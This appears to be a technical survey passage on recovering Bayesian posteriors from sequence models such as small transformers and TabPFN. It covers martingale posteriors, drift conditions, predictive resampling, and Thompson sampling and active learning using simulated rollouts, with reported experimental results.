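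Simulating continuations requires only that the predictions converge. The shortcut of approximating the posterior by a normal distribution requires the remaining drift to shrink faster than the remaining uncertainty, which usually falls like $1/\sqrt n$. If $b_k$ is the drift at step $k$, the quasi-martingale version of this requirement is that $\sum_k\sqrt{k}\,\mathbb{E}|b_k|$ is finite, and the main signed version is that $\sqrt n\sum_{k\ge n}b_k$ goes to zero.

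These requirements differ a great deal in practice. Suppose the drift at step $k$ typically has size $k^{-\beta}$. The basic quasi-martingale condition then requires $\beta > 1$, and the weighted one requires $\beta > 1.5$. But if the signs are effectively random, the drifts from step $n$ onwards add up to only about $n^{1/2-\beta}$, so the weighted signed condition requires $\beta > 1$.

A model's predictions can converge to a limit that doesn't reflect what the model has learned. The hedging rule's drift always points towards 1/2, and its size is a tenth of the prediction's distance from 1/2, divided by n + 3. That distance shrinks roughly like $n^{-0.1}$ in simulations, so the drift shrinks roughly like $n^{-1.1}$ and the rule meets the basic quasi-martingale condition. Its predictions converge, and in every simulation the limit is 1/2, whatever flips the rule started with. Someone who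 simulated for long enough would wrongly conclude that the model assigned all its probability to the coin being fair.

### Results for small transformers

Fortini and colleagues tested two small transformers on coin flips. Both had two layers and no position encodings, and were trained on sequences of 1,024 flips with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. One was trained for 600 steps on 9,600 coins, and the other for 50,000 steps on 800,000 coins. These networks are order-invariant by design, so for binary data they can depart from exchangeability only through drift.

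Each network generated 16 sequences of about 10,000 flips, and the researchers calculated the exact drift at nearly every flip. They also tested eight versions of the uniform-prior rule with added noise of a known size. Their method recovered each known value of β to within 0.03.

| | 600 training steps | 50,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the drift | 4.5 millionths | 1.7 millionths |
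| Estimated β | 1.155 | 1.108 |
| Basic quasi-martingale condition (β > 1) | Met | Met |
| Weighted quasi-martingale condition (β > 1.5) | Not met | Not met |
| Signed conditions | Consistent | Consistent |
| Squared total drift after flip 2,000, relative to the sum of squared changes | 0.64 | 0.005 |

Both networks pass the signed conditions, but the researchers judged these by eye and describe the exercise as a search for gross violations. Taking square roots of the last row gives a more useful comparison. The drift that the 600-step network still had to accumulate was about 80% as large as the random movement left in its predictions, which is too large to ignore. For the 50,000-step network, the drift was negligible, at about 7%.

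This difference is not visible in β. It was slightly lower after longer training, even though the drift was smaller, and the hedging rule's value of 1.1 is almost the same as the better network's. An estimate from a few thousand flips also cannot establish what happens in an infinite sequence, especially since most of each simulation lies beyond the training length.

After the short training run of 600 steps, the network also changed its predictions too little in simulations where nearly all the flips were heads or nearly all were tails. The squared changes in its predictions after flip 2,000 added up to only 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct total. Because the predictions settled too quickly, a posterior recovered from them would be too narrow.

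In one corrupted rule, noise moved each prediction by no more than about 0.00025 on average, too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. But after 2,000 flips, a correct update is about that small too, and from then on the squared changes in the rule's predictions added up to roughly ten times the correct total.

### Results for TabPFN

The evidence on TabPFN is less precise. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* that TabPFN fails the martingale test. Fortini and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the simulation suggests TabPFN may deviate from the martingale property and is hard to reproduce because its set-up isn't fully described. Neither group says how large the violation is when citing the result.

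Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, checked the almost c.i.d. condition visually and concluded that TabPFN also departs from it, though they call the deviations subtle. This is evidence that the drift is not zero, but it does not measure the drift's size, so the drift cannot be compared with the model's uncertainty.

The most detailed test is Fortini and colleagues' experiment with four possible inputs. They started with 25 simulated rows, used TabPFN-2.5 to generate 1,000 more labels, and repeated this 100 times. The estimated β was 0.87 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.98) with an ensemble of 8 and 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) with an ensemble of 16. Taken at face value, both estimates fail even the basic quasi-martingale condition, which requires β above 1.

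However, the drift late in these simulations was close to the limits of numerical and sampling precision. Noise of a constant size makes the measured drift level off even if the real drift keeps shrinking, which lowers the estimated β. The researchers therefore treat the basic condition as unresolved, and they saw no sign that the weighted condition holds. Aswadi and colleagues report that the TabPFN diagnostics in the later version of the paper are still inconclusive.

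The two groups that wanted to simulate data with TabPFN drew opposite conclusions. Nagler and Rügamer use it only for the first prediction, then switch to a simpler update formula that satisfies the martingale property exactly. They do this partly because TabPFN's predictions are incoherent and partly to avoid the cubic growth in computation that makes long simulations with a PFN slow. The switch guarantees that the predictions converge, but the resulting uncertainty depends on the update formula as well as on TabPFN.

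Ng and colleagues use TabPFN for every step. They found that its simulations were stable and that the resulting intervals had close to the intended coverage, and they infer that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary. They are right that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, they check stability by testing whether the average distance between an estimate from the original data and one from the extended data levels off, and a slow drift can look level. The hedging rule's average prediction falls by 0.053 over the first 1,000 simulated flips and by only 0.006 over the next 1,000, although most of its fall to 1/2 is still to come.

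Whether the violations matter depends on how someone uses the model. For a single prediction from a fixed table, accuracy matters more than coherence, and a small drift is harmless. In a long simulation, drift carries over from each step to the next and can accumulate. Users can measure the accumulated drift on their own table with little extra computation by comparing the average final prediction across simulations with the first prediction. With 100 simulations, the standard error of that average is a tenth of the standard deviation of the final predictions, so a drift of more than about a fifth of that standard deviation will usually be detectable.

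## Recovering a posterior by simulating future observations

A coin known to be fair and an untested coin both get a predicted probability of 1/2 for heads, but long simulations distinguish them. If a model simulates thousands of flips of the fair coin, about half land heads in each simulation. For the untested coin, one simulation might have 10% heads and the next 80%. These long-run frequencies are draws from the model's posterior for the coin's bias, so simulation can recover a posterior from a model that outputs only one-step predictions.

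### Why the simulations sample the posterior

Suppose a model's predictive rule is exchangeable and its context contains some coin flips. We can generate the rest of the sequence by drawing a probability of heads θ from the posterior and flipping a coin with that probability forever. We can also draw one flip from the model's current prediction, add it to the context, and repeat. By de Finetti's theorem, both methods give the future flips the same joint distribution. In the first method, the frequency of heads converges to θ by the law of large numbers. In the second, the frequency must therefore also converge, and the distribution of its limit is the posterior.

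*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) starts from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob that covers other kinds of parameters. The posterior mean of θ is a martingale, so it converges as observations accumulate, and Doob proved that its limit is θ. The theorem requires θ to have a finite mean and different values of θ to give the data different distributions, because even an endless sequence of observations could not distinguish two values that gave the same distribution.

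Fong and colleagues give an example in which measurements have variance 1 and an unknown mean with a standard normal prior. After ten measurements, the posterior for the mean is centred on 1.84 and has variance 1/11. They then simulated 1,000 more measurements, many times over, and recorded the final posterior mean each time. The exact variance of these final means is 1/11 − 1/1011, which is 98.9% of the posterior variance after ten measurements.

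### The algorithm

1. Put the observed data in the model's context.
2. Sample the next observation from the model's prediction and add it to the context.
3. Repeat step 2 until the context contains N simulated observations.
4. Calculate the statistic of interest, such as the frequency of heads, from the completed sequence and record it.
5. Remove the simulated observations and start again, until there are R recorded values.

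The recorded values are approximate draws from the posterior, or from the prior if the context starts empty. The procedure takes R × N predictions, though the R rollouts can run in parallel.

Fong and colleagues call this *predictive resampling*, and they use it with predictive rules that don't come from a prior. The distribution of the statistic's limiting value is a *martingale posterior*. The statistic can be anything that minimises an average loss over the completed data, such as a mean, a median or a set of regression coefficients. If the rule is c.i.d., its predictions converge and simulating adds no bias on average. If the rule comes from a prior and a likelihood, and the statistic is the corresponding parameter, the martingale posterior equals the usual posterior. Battiston and Cappello's *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) also traces this result to Doob.

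The simplest example is the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which draws each new observation at random from all those so far, including the simulated ones. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the simulated long-run frequency of heads follows a Beta(5, 27) distribution. The method uses the observed-frequency rule again, which works reasonably well once there are 32 real flips to draw from. The ordinary bootstrap also resamples the data but never adds the new draws to the pool.

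Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, had already worked backwards from a predictive rule to its implied model. They studied Newton's algorithm, a fast method for estimating how a hidden quantity varies across a population. People often used it to approximate a Bayesian model based on the Dirichlet process. They proved that the algorithm's predictive rule is c.i.d. and therefore implies its own posterior. But under mild conditions the implied prior produces only continuous distributions, whereas the Dirichlet process produces only discrete ones, so the algorithm approximates a different model from the one its users intended.

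### The cost of stopping early

In the coin-flip experiment from the introduction, Aswadi and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each. The exact posterior after 5 heads in 32 flips is a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 28, which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064.

Even a perfect model would give a slightly narrower distribution, because every rollout stops. If v is the posterior variance, the number of heads in N simulated flips has variance N(34 + N)v. The frequency of heads in the completed sequence divides this number, plus the 5 observed heads, by 32 + N, so its variance is

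$$\frac{N(34+N)}{(32+N)^2}\,v.$$

| Simulated flips | Share of the posterior variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52% | 0.046 |
| 320 | 91% | 0.062 |
| 450 | 94% | 0.062 |
| 3,200 | 99% | 0.064 |

The 32 observed flips are the same in every rollout, so the completed frequencies vary too little unless the simulated flips greatly outnumber the observed ones. Leaving the observed flips out makes the frequency vary too much, because a short run of flips is a noisy measure of the bias. Its variance is then (34 + N)/N times the correct variance v, or 206% of v for N = 32. One can instead use the model's final prediction, which has exactly the right mean and N/(34 + N) of the right variance, and correct the spread by rescaling.

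For a rule like this one, capturing 90% of the variance takes about nine simulated observations for every real one, or about 9,000 simulated rows for a table of 1,000. Longer rollouts risk exceeding the lengths on which the network trained. Aswadi and colleagues' rollouts reached 482 flips, just under the training length of 511.

### How errors feed into later steps

Every history in training comes from a real task, but during a rollout the history increasingly consists of the model's own output, and the model treats each simulated flip as evidence. If the predicted probability of heads is slightly too high, the model generates slightly too many heads, which raise the next prediction further.

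The hedging rule from the previous section moves the uniform-prior prediction a tenth of the way towards 1/2. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it predicts 0.209 instead of 0.176, an error of 0.03. The error grows during simulation because the rule pulls each prediction towards 1/2. After 450 simulated flips, the average frequency of heads in the completed sequence is 0.25, so the posterior mean is off by 0.07, more than the posterior's standard deviation. Errors in random directions do less harm because they partly cancel.

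More rollouts don't help with this. They reduce the sampling noise in the recovered distribution, but every rollout has the same bias.

### Why matching predictions does not identify the posterior

Researchers usually test whether a network is Bayesian by comparing its predictions with those of an exact Bayesian. Aswadi and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss large differences in the posterior. In their example from the section on training, a normal prior and a spike-and-slab prior give the same mean predictions after one observation. But under the spike-and-slab prior, the two weights are probably close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5) lies between these clusters. Fitting a regression to long continuations would reveal the clusters.

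Comparing whole predictive distributions helps, but for categories such as heads and tails, the next prediction depends only on the posterior mean. Two priors from an earlier example, a Beta(2, 2) and one split evenly between biases of about 0.28 and 0.72, give identical predictions for the first three flips, whatever the results, and differ only from the fourth. A test on three flips would therefore show no difference, but long rollouts under the second prior would all end with a fraction of heads near 0.28 or 0.72.

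A complete predictive rule determines the prior, because de Finetti's mixture is unique, but a test covers only some histories, usually short ones. Rollouts also check how the model would respond to data it has not yet received.

### Recovered posteriors in three task families

Aswadi and colleagues tried the method on two-layer transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks. For each network, they compared the recovered posterior with the exact posteriors under two priors. The memorising prior contains only the training tasks, and the generalising prior is the distribution from which those tasks were drawn. The regression network outputs probabilities for 256 bins, and the rollouts are sampled from these probabilities.

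| | Linear regression | Balls from urns | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parameter | 8 coefficients | 12 colour proportions | 10 × 10 transition probabilities |
| Training tasks | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Observations in the prompt | 8 pairs | 16 draws | 8 symbols |
| Recovered prior | Matches the training tasks | Matches the training tasks | Matches the training tasks |
| Posterior, prompt from a training task | Memorising | Memorising | Memorising, less clearly |
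| Posterior, prompt from a new task | Neither | Memorising | Memorising, less clearly |

Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the recovery method caused the mismatch on new regression tasks. One possible explanation is the length of the rollouts. Even a network that had memorised its training tasks perfectly would continue the eight unfamiliar pairs with 56 pairs from a training task. Because they fit the coefficients to all 64 pairs, the result would lie roughly an eighth of the way from the training task to the new one and match neither posterior. For the urns, the prompt makes up only a sixteenth of the completed sequence, which may be why the problem did not appear there. Fitting the coefficients to the simulated pairs alone would be an easy way to check this explanation.

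In all three families, training on more tasks moved the networks from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one, consistent with the results on task diversity. For the urns, the recovered posteriors showed this change but the predictions for 16 draws did not, which is good evidence that the extra simulation is worthwhile.

### Supplying future inputs

Simulating a new table row also requires an input, which a PFN does not predict. Aswadi and colleagues knew the distribution of their inputs and sampled from it. With real tables, researchers usually either resample the inputs already in the table or simulate repeated labels at one fixed input.

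If the inputs carry no information about how labels depend on them, an exact Bayesian's posterior for that relation doesn't depend on where the simulated inputs lie, as long as enough of them lie where they are informative. But the statistic may still depend on where they lie. For example, the best straight line through a curve can have a different slope for inputs between 0 and 1 than for inputs between 5 and 6. An analyst who wants the slope for a whole population therefore needs simulated inputs that resemble that population.

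### TabMGP: using TabPFN at every step

Ng and colleagues developed TabMGP, which uses TabPFN as the predictive rule at every step. Each step draws an input at random from the rows so far, samples a label from TabPFN's prediction, and adds the new row to the table. After 500 steps, or more if the results settle slowly, the program fits a linear or logistic regression to the completed table and records the coefficients. The regression only summarizes the table, so TabPFN's predictions don't have to be linear.

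They tested the method on 11 simulated problems and 19 based on real data sets, with 100 samples from each. For each real data set, they treated the coefficients fitted to all the data as the true ones and gave the methods small samples of that data. *Coverage* is how often a region contains the true value over repeated data sets. The table gives the range of coverage in each group of problems for regions meant to contain all the true coefficients 95% of the time.

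| Problems | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula method | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated (7) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Linear, real (9) | 0.90–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two classes, simulated (4) | 0.78–0.91 | 0.78–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Two classes, real (8) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Three or more classes, real (2) | 0.93–0.97 | 0.68–0.79 | Not tested | 0.88–0.91 |

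These are strong results for a method with almost nothing to tune, particularly on the real data. The normal approximation also has good coverage, but its regions are usually much larger. On a wine classification problem with three or more classes, the total variance of the coefficients was 26.25 under the normal approximation, compared with 11.04 under TabMGP. The Bayesian bootstrap does badly on the simulated linear problems because it has only 20 rows to resample.

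Ng and colleagues also included a conventional Bayesian model, whose coverage fell as low as 0.09 on the wine data. It is a weak benchmark because they centred its prior on an estimate from the same data, which counts the data twice and roughly halves the variance. They report a version with a broad prior in an appendix.

TabMGP does worst on the simulated two-class problems, perhaps partly because the rollouts stop early. These tables have 100 rows, so 500 simulated rows would capture only about 83% of the variance if TabPFN behaved like the coin rule. For a joint region for 11 coefficients, that alone would lower coverage from 95% to about 87%. Ng and colleagues report that coverage stabilises when rollouts are long enough, but they checked this on the problems slowest to settle.

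Each posterior sample takes about 70 seconds for class labels and 200 seconds for continuous ones. Ng and colleagues expect faster code to reduce these times.

### Switching to a copula update

Nagler and Rügamer, as the previous section mentioned, use TabPFN only for the first prediction. They choose an input x, take TabPFN's predicted distribution for its label, and simulate many more labels at the same input. After each simulated label y′, a simple formula updates the distribution:

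$$P_k(y)=(1-\alpha_k)\,P_{k-1}(y)+\alpha_k\,H\big(P_{k-1}(y),\,P_{k-1}(y')\big).$$

Here P(y) is the probability that a label is at most y, and H is a slightly smoothed step from 0 to 1 at y′, derived from a Gaussian copula. Each update moves the distribution a fraction α of the way towards the label just drawn from it. The average of H over possible labels equals the current distribution, so the martingale property holds exactly.

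The fraction α shrinks as labels accumulate, but more slowly when the table has many input columns, because relations with many inputs are harder to estimate. With 200 rows and ten inputs, truncating the simulation at 1,000 labels would therefore make the intervals almost 40% too narrow. Nagler and Rügamer correct for this by enlarging α, after which 50 simulated labels are enough.

They tested intervals for the 90th percentile of the label on eight real data sets, with a target coverage of 90%. Because the true percentile was unknown, they compared the intervals with the prediction of a second TabPFN given four times as much data. Coverage ranged from 79% to 99%, versus 57% to 90% for an ordinary bootstrap of TabPFN. The method took 5 to 21 seconds per data set.

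The weakness of this approach is that TabPFN supplies the centre of the posterior but not its spread. The spread, measured in probabilities, depends on the update formula, which uses only the numbers of rows and inputs, so two tables of the same size get similar uncertainty even if one has a clear pattern and the other has none. The formula is also so cautious that its wide intervals easily achieve high coverage. With 200 rows and ten inputs, it gives a probability of 1/2 a posterior standard deviation of about 0.47 if we ignore the smoothing, and the maximum possible for any probability is 0.5.

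### Estimating the variance without simulation

Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation by using the changes in a model's predictions as it reads the real data. Let $p_k$ be the prediction after k observations. Their *predictive central limit theorem* gives conditions under which the posterior for the limit of the predictions is approximately normal:

$$\theta\mid x_{1:n}\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(p_n,\;\frac{V_n}{n}\right),\qquad V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\,(p_k-p_{k-1})^2.$$

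The formula follows from the martingale property, which makes the posterior variance equal to the expected sum of all future squared changes. In a rule like the coin rule, the change at step k is typically about c/k for some constant c, so the squared changes after step n add up to about c²/n. We can estimate c² by multiplying each past squared change by k² and averaging the results.

For 5 heads in 32 flips, the uniform-prior rule gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.056 if the heads all come first and 0.061 if they come last, compared with the exact value of 0.064. The estimate depends on the order of the data, even though the prediction does not. It is also usually too low for short sequences, because the prior keeps the first few changes in the prediction small. Fortini and colleagues offer a second estimate, $U_n$, which averages over possible next observations and doesn't depend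 on order.

For a table, $p_k$ is TabPFN's prediction at a chosen input given the first k rows. The calculation requires n predictions and no simulated inputs or labels. Subtracting the posterior variance from the total predictive variance leaves the aleatoric part. Fortini and colleagues had to assume that TabPFN meets the theorem's conditions and that its uncertainty shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, because sampling noise made both too hard to measure.

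The experiments used simulated tables with ten inputs. The target is a probability, such as the chance that a label falls below some value, and the intended coverage is 95%. The results table gives coverage, with the average width in brackets. Its last line gives the share of data sets in which the $V_n$ bands covered every test point at once.

| Method | Linear, 200 rows | Linear, 1,000 rows | Dependent, 200 rows | Dependent, 1,000 rows | Poisson, 200 rows | Poisson, 1,000 rows |
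|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_n$ | 0.97 (0.39) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.90 (0.38) | 0.99 (0.29) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.10) |
| $U_n$ | 0.98 (0.47) | 1.00 (0.53) | 0.96 (0.51) | 1.00 (0.64) | 0.90 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.25) |
| Bootstrap | 0.93 (0.42) | 0.91 (0.30) | 0.94 (0.47) | 0.92 (0.35) | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.10) |
| Copula method | 0.98 (0.85) | 1.00 (0.55) | 0.97 (0.89) | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.00) |
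| $V_n$, all points | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

With 200 rows, the $V_n$ bands are too narrow to cover all the test points reliably, and on the Poisson data they do so only 48% of the time. Coverage is much better with 1,000 rows. Each figure is based on only 50 data sets and has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the shortfall with 200 rows.

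The widths are less reassuring, because a posterior should narrow as data accumulate and not all of these bands do. The $V_n$ bands narrow on the linear and dependent data, but on the Poisson data they widen from 0.07 to 0.10, so the better coverage there comes partly from wider bands. The $U_n$ bands are wider with 1,000 rows than with 200 in all three cases. On the dependent data with 500 rows, the $U_n$ bands for all test points at once have an average width of 1.24, which is wider than the interval from 0 to 1 that contains every probability.

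The copula method's bands are about as wide as its update formula suggests, except on the Poisson data, where they collapse. This may be because the method's convergence proof assumes a continuous distribution, and Poisson labels are counts.

Epistemic uncertainty should be high where there are few data, and Fortini and colleagues also found this in several tests of the method. When they left a gap in the range of inputs, the bands changed visibly in six of seven simulated problems. In a logistic regression with one input, epistemic uncertainty was highest outside the range of the data.

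In two classification problems with interlocking shapes, however, the method gave low estimates of epistemic uncertainty in regions far from the data. TabPFN gives every class about the same probability in those regions, and adding rows barely changes these probabilities. $V_n$ measures only such changes, so it is close to zero, and the method treats nearly all the uncertainty as irreducible noise. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could be useful in a search for new molecules, where candidates far from known ones may be unstable or toxic. For most other purposes it is a serious fault, because a user would conclude that more data from those regions could not improve the predictions.

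## Choosing actions with joint rather than single predictions

The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters most when someone must choose an action, because some actions yield useful data and others don't. Suppose coin A is fair, while coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A perfect model assigns probability 1/2 to heads on the next flip of either coin. But it assigns two heads in a row probability 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B, because one flip of B removes all uncertainty about B.

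*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* turns a pair like this into a decision problem. Suppose a player chooses a coin for each of ten flips and wants as many heads as possible. Flipping A every time gives five heads on average. The player does better by flipping B first, then staying with B after heads or switching to A after tails. This gives ten heads if the first flip is heads and an average of 4.5 if it is tails, so 7.25 overall. Someone who compares only the predictions for the next flip has no reason to start with B.

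We can apply the remedy with the same autoregressive model, because the rollouts described in the previous section already give joint predictions for several flips.

### What separate predictions lose

Suppose a forecaster predicts K future observations separately, giving each one the distribution that the model currently assigns to the next observation. Mittal and colleagues calculate the cost for a model whose predictions are exactly right. Compared with the joint prediction, the expected log loss rises by

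$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} I(Y_i;\,Y_{1:i-1}\mid D),$$

where D is the data so far and $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ are the future observations. The *mutual information* $I(U;V)$ is the average of $\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$. It measures how much knowing V lowers the log loss on U, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The result follows from the chain rule, because the joint prediction for $Y_i$ uses the earlier future observations and the separate prediction ignores them. For coin A the loss is zero. For coin B, every flip after the first costs log 2, or 0.69 nats.

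The loss has a simple formula for normal measurements with an unknown mean. If r is the posterior variance of the mean divided by the noise variance, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[K\log(1+r)-\log(1+Kr)\big].$$

The first term comes from the K separate predictions, and the second corrects for the correlation that the shared mean creates. With r = 1 and K = 10, the loss is ½(6.93 − 2.40), or about 2.27 nats. The loss shrinks as measurements reduce uncertainty about the mean. After nine more real measurements, r falls to 0.1 and the loss on the next ten is only 0.13 nats.

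### Thompson sampling

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly chooses among actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards and observes only the reward of the chosen arm. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. To keep regret low, the player needs to explore enough to find the best arm without wasting too many rounds on bad ones.

*Thompson sampling* draws one value of each arm's average reward from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. Suppose one coin has given 7 heads in 10 flips and another has never been flipped, both with uniform priors. The untested coin is the better one with probability 1/3, so Thompson sampling flips it next with probability 1/3, even though its predicted probability of heads is lower.

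Mittal and colleagues prove that regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds if the player replaces the posterior draw with one simulated reward. In their proof, one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a normally distributed reward with a known negative mean. If that mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, a simulated reward from the second arm is positive 16% of the time. The player therefore chooses the worse arm in 16% of rounds, no matter how many rounds are played, and loses 1 on average each time.

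This player has nothing left to learn, so choosing the arm with the higher predicted mean would give no regret. The theorem covers only one way of using next-step predictions. But choosing by predicted mean fails in the earlier example, where it would ignore the untested coin as long as the other coin's prediction stayed above 1/2.

### Simulating the missing outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, carry out Thompson sampling with rollouts. They work with *potential outcomes*, meaning what each action would produce in each round, whether or not the player chooses it. In every round, the algorithm follows these steps:

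1. Make a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, and fill in the outcomes observed so far.
2. Complete each row with a rollout from the model.
3. Choose the action with the highest average reward over its completed row.
4. Discard the simulated outcomes and record the real one.

If the model's joint probabilities are correct, each simulated table is a draw from the posterior for the real table, so this method is exactly Thompson sampling. The proof uses only the chain rule. It doesn't require an infinite sequence or de Finetti's theorem, because the unknown quantity is an average over a fixed number of rounds.

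In a simulated problem with ten actions and binary rewards, a small network trained on past actions had almost as little regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. A second test used about 11,000 news articles, with clicks as rewards and headlines known in advance. The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no headlines.

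The uncertainty estimates were more impressive. Cai and colleagues built intervals for the click rates of 2,280 held-out articles. All the rollout methods reached the intended coverage, but an ensemble of 50 neural networks fell far short. They suggest that the ensemble captures uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a given headline, but not about how far a particular article may differ from that average.

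They also tried several ways of choosing actions with the same trained network. Simulating a single reward led to endless exploration and linear regret. Averaging many rewards, each drawn separately from the current prediction, also did badly, because the average approaches the predicted mean and the player hardly explores. Rollouts avoided both problems, and simulating 500 outcomes per action worked about as well as filling the whole table.

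*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems where each round brings new information, such as a user's characteristics. The extended method fits a decision rule to each completed table and applies it to the current user. In two settings with ten actions and 500 rounds, it had much lower regret than three simpler ways of using the same network.

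### Bandits and active learning with transformers

Mittal and colleagues compared joint and single predictions in transformers, using a two-armed bandit with normally distributed rewards and one arm much noisier than the other. Over 100 rounds, averaging 100 rewards from a rollout gave up to 60% less regret than simulating one reward.

They also tested *active learning*, where the learner chooses which inputs to label. The one-step method picks the input whose next label has the highest predicted variance, but that variance may only reflect noisy labels. The multi-step method simulates 20 successive labels at each input and averages them, repeats this 20 times, and picks the input whose averages vary most. It reached the same accuracy as the one-step method with nearly ten times fewer labels.

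The tenfold saving came from a problem that favoured rollouts, because its inputs formed 100 clusters, some with much noisier labels than others. If the noise were equal everywhere, it would add the same amount to every variance, and exact versions of the two methods would rank the inputs identically.

### How prediction errors affect regret

For rewards between 0 and 1, K actions and T rounds, Cai and colleagues prove that the average regret per round is at most

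$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. In the second, ε is the model's excess log loss over a whole sequence of T outcomes for one action.

We can measure ε on ordinary sequences, even though the player's choices determine which outcomes the model receives, because each action's potential outcomes are exchangeable. Given the first nine outcomes a player observes from an action, the tenth has the same distribution whichever rounds those outcomes came from. If the actions are also independent, the divergence between the true table and the model's version is exactly Kε, however the player chooses actions. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the expected regret can differ between the two.

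The data must be exchangeable for this argument, but the model need not be, which is a real advantage for trained transformers.

However, the bound is useful only when ε is very small. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the first term is 0.11. To keep the second term that small, ε must be at most 0.0023 nats over all 1,000 predictions. The earlier model that gave heads a probability of 0.52 for a fair coin had an excess of 0.8 nats over 1,000 flips. With that excess, the second term is 2, which makes the bound useless because regret per round cannot exceed 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound that imperfect networks can choose well.

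The second term also doesn't shrink as T grows, and Cai and colleagues give an example where the harm persists. Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and a risky arm does so either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with equal chance. A faulty model gives the better version of the risky arm a probability of one in a million. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling with this model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever trying the risky arm. The player loses about 1/8 per round on average and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Someone who watched the better version's rewards would typically reach even odds between the two versions after about 25 of them. A bad prior can therefore do lasting harm to decisions even when its effect on passive prediction soon fades.

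### What the method assumes

Each action's full sequence of potential outcomes, observed or not, must be exchangeable, even though the player chooses actions adaptively. This assumption fails if, for example, an article becomes less interesting during the day. A separate assumption, that actions are independent, prevents the player from using clicks on one article to learn about a similar one.

Training is easiest with complete rows from past tasks. Real records usually contain outcomes only for the actions that an earlier system chose, and that system may have based its choices on information the records omit. Cai and colleagues suggest filling gaps by resampling observed rewards, but acknowledge that limited or confounded records are still a problem.

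The rollouts must also be accurate as a whole, which is why ε covers the entire sequence. For contextual problems, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the distribution of future contexts is known and that past rewards don't affect it.

### Thompson sampling without rollouts

Rollouts for every action in every round take a lot of computation. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, instead adapt the predictive central limit theorem from the previous section. They calculate a PFN's mean prediction from the first 2, 4, 8, ... observations, and estimate the variance term as

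$$\hat V=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}t_j\,(m_{t_j}-m_{t_{j-1}})^2,$$

where $m_t$ is the prediction after t observations and each $t_j$ is twice the one before. Thompson sampling then draws each arm's average reward from a normal distribution with mean $m_{t_J}$ and variance $\hat V/t_J$.

For 1,000 observations, this takes nine predictions per arm instead of 1,000. But the estimate averages only eight squared changes, so its standard error is about half as large as the estimate itself if the changes are roughly normal. The draw also leaves out all observations after the 512th until the next doubling.

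Even so, the method had the best average rank on nonlinear simulated problems and on bandits made from classification data sets. It also had the highest estimated value on data from a mobile-health trial. However, the theory requires the model's drift to shrink quickly, and tests on TabPFN gave no sign that it shrinks fast enough. The regret bound also multiplies each round's sampling error by the number of rounds left. If the error in the action probabilities were 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds, the penalty would be half the largest possible regret.

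### Bayesian optimisation with TabPFN

*Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as a model's error under different training settings. After each evaluation, a rule uses the predicted mean and uncertainty to choose the next point. Fortini and colleagues argue that existing methods based on TabPFN use the total predictive variance as this uncertainty, and so evaluate too many points in noisy regions.

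Suppose one point has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, while another has 0.8 and 0.1. The total standard deviations are 1.00 and 0.81, so a search guided by total variance selects the first point, where there is little to learn.

A single prediction does not show how much of its variance is noise, but a simulator provides the noiseless value and the noise variance at every point it generates. In *Decoupled PFNs*, Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) used these as extra training targets for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, another tabular model, so that each network outputs the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

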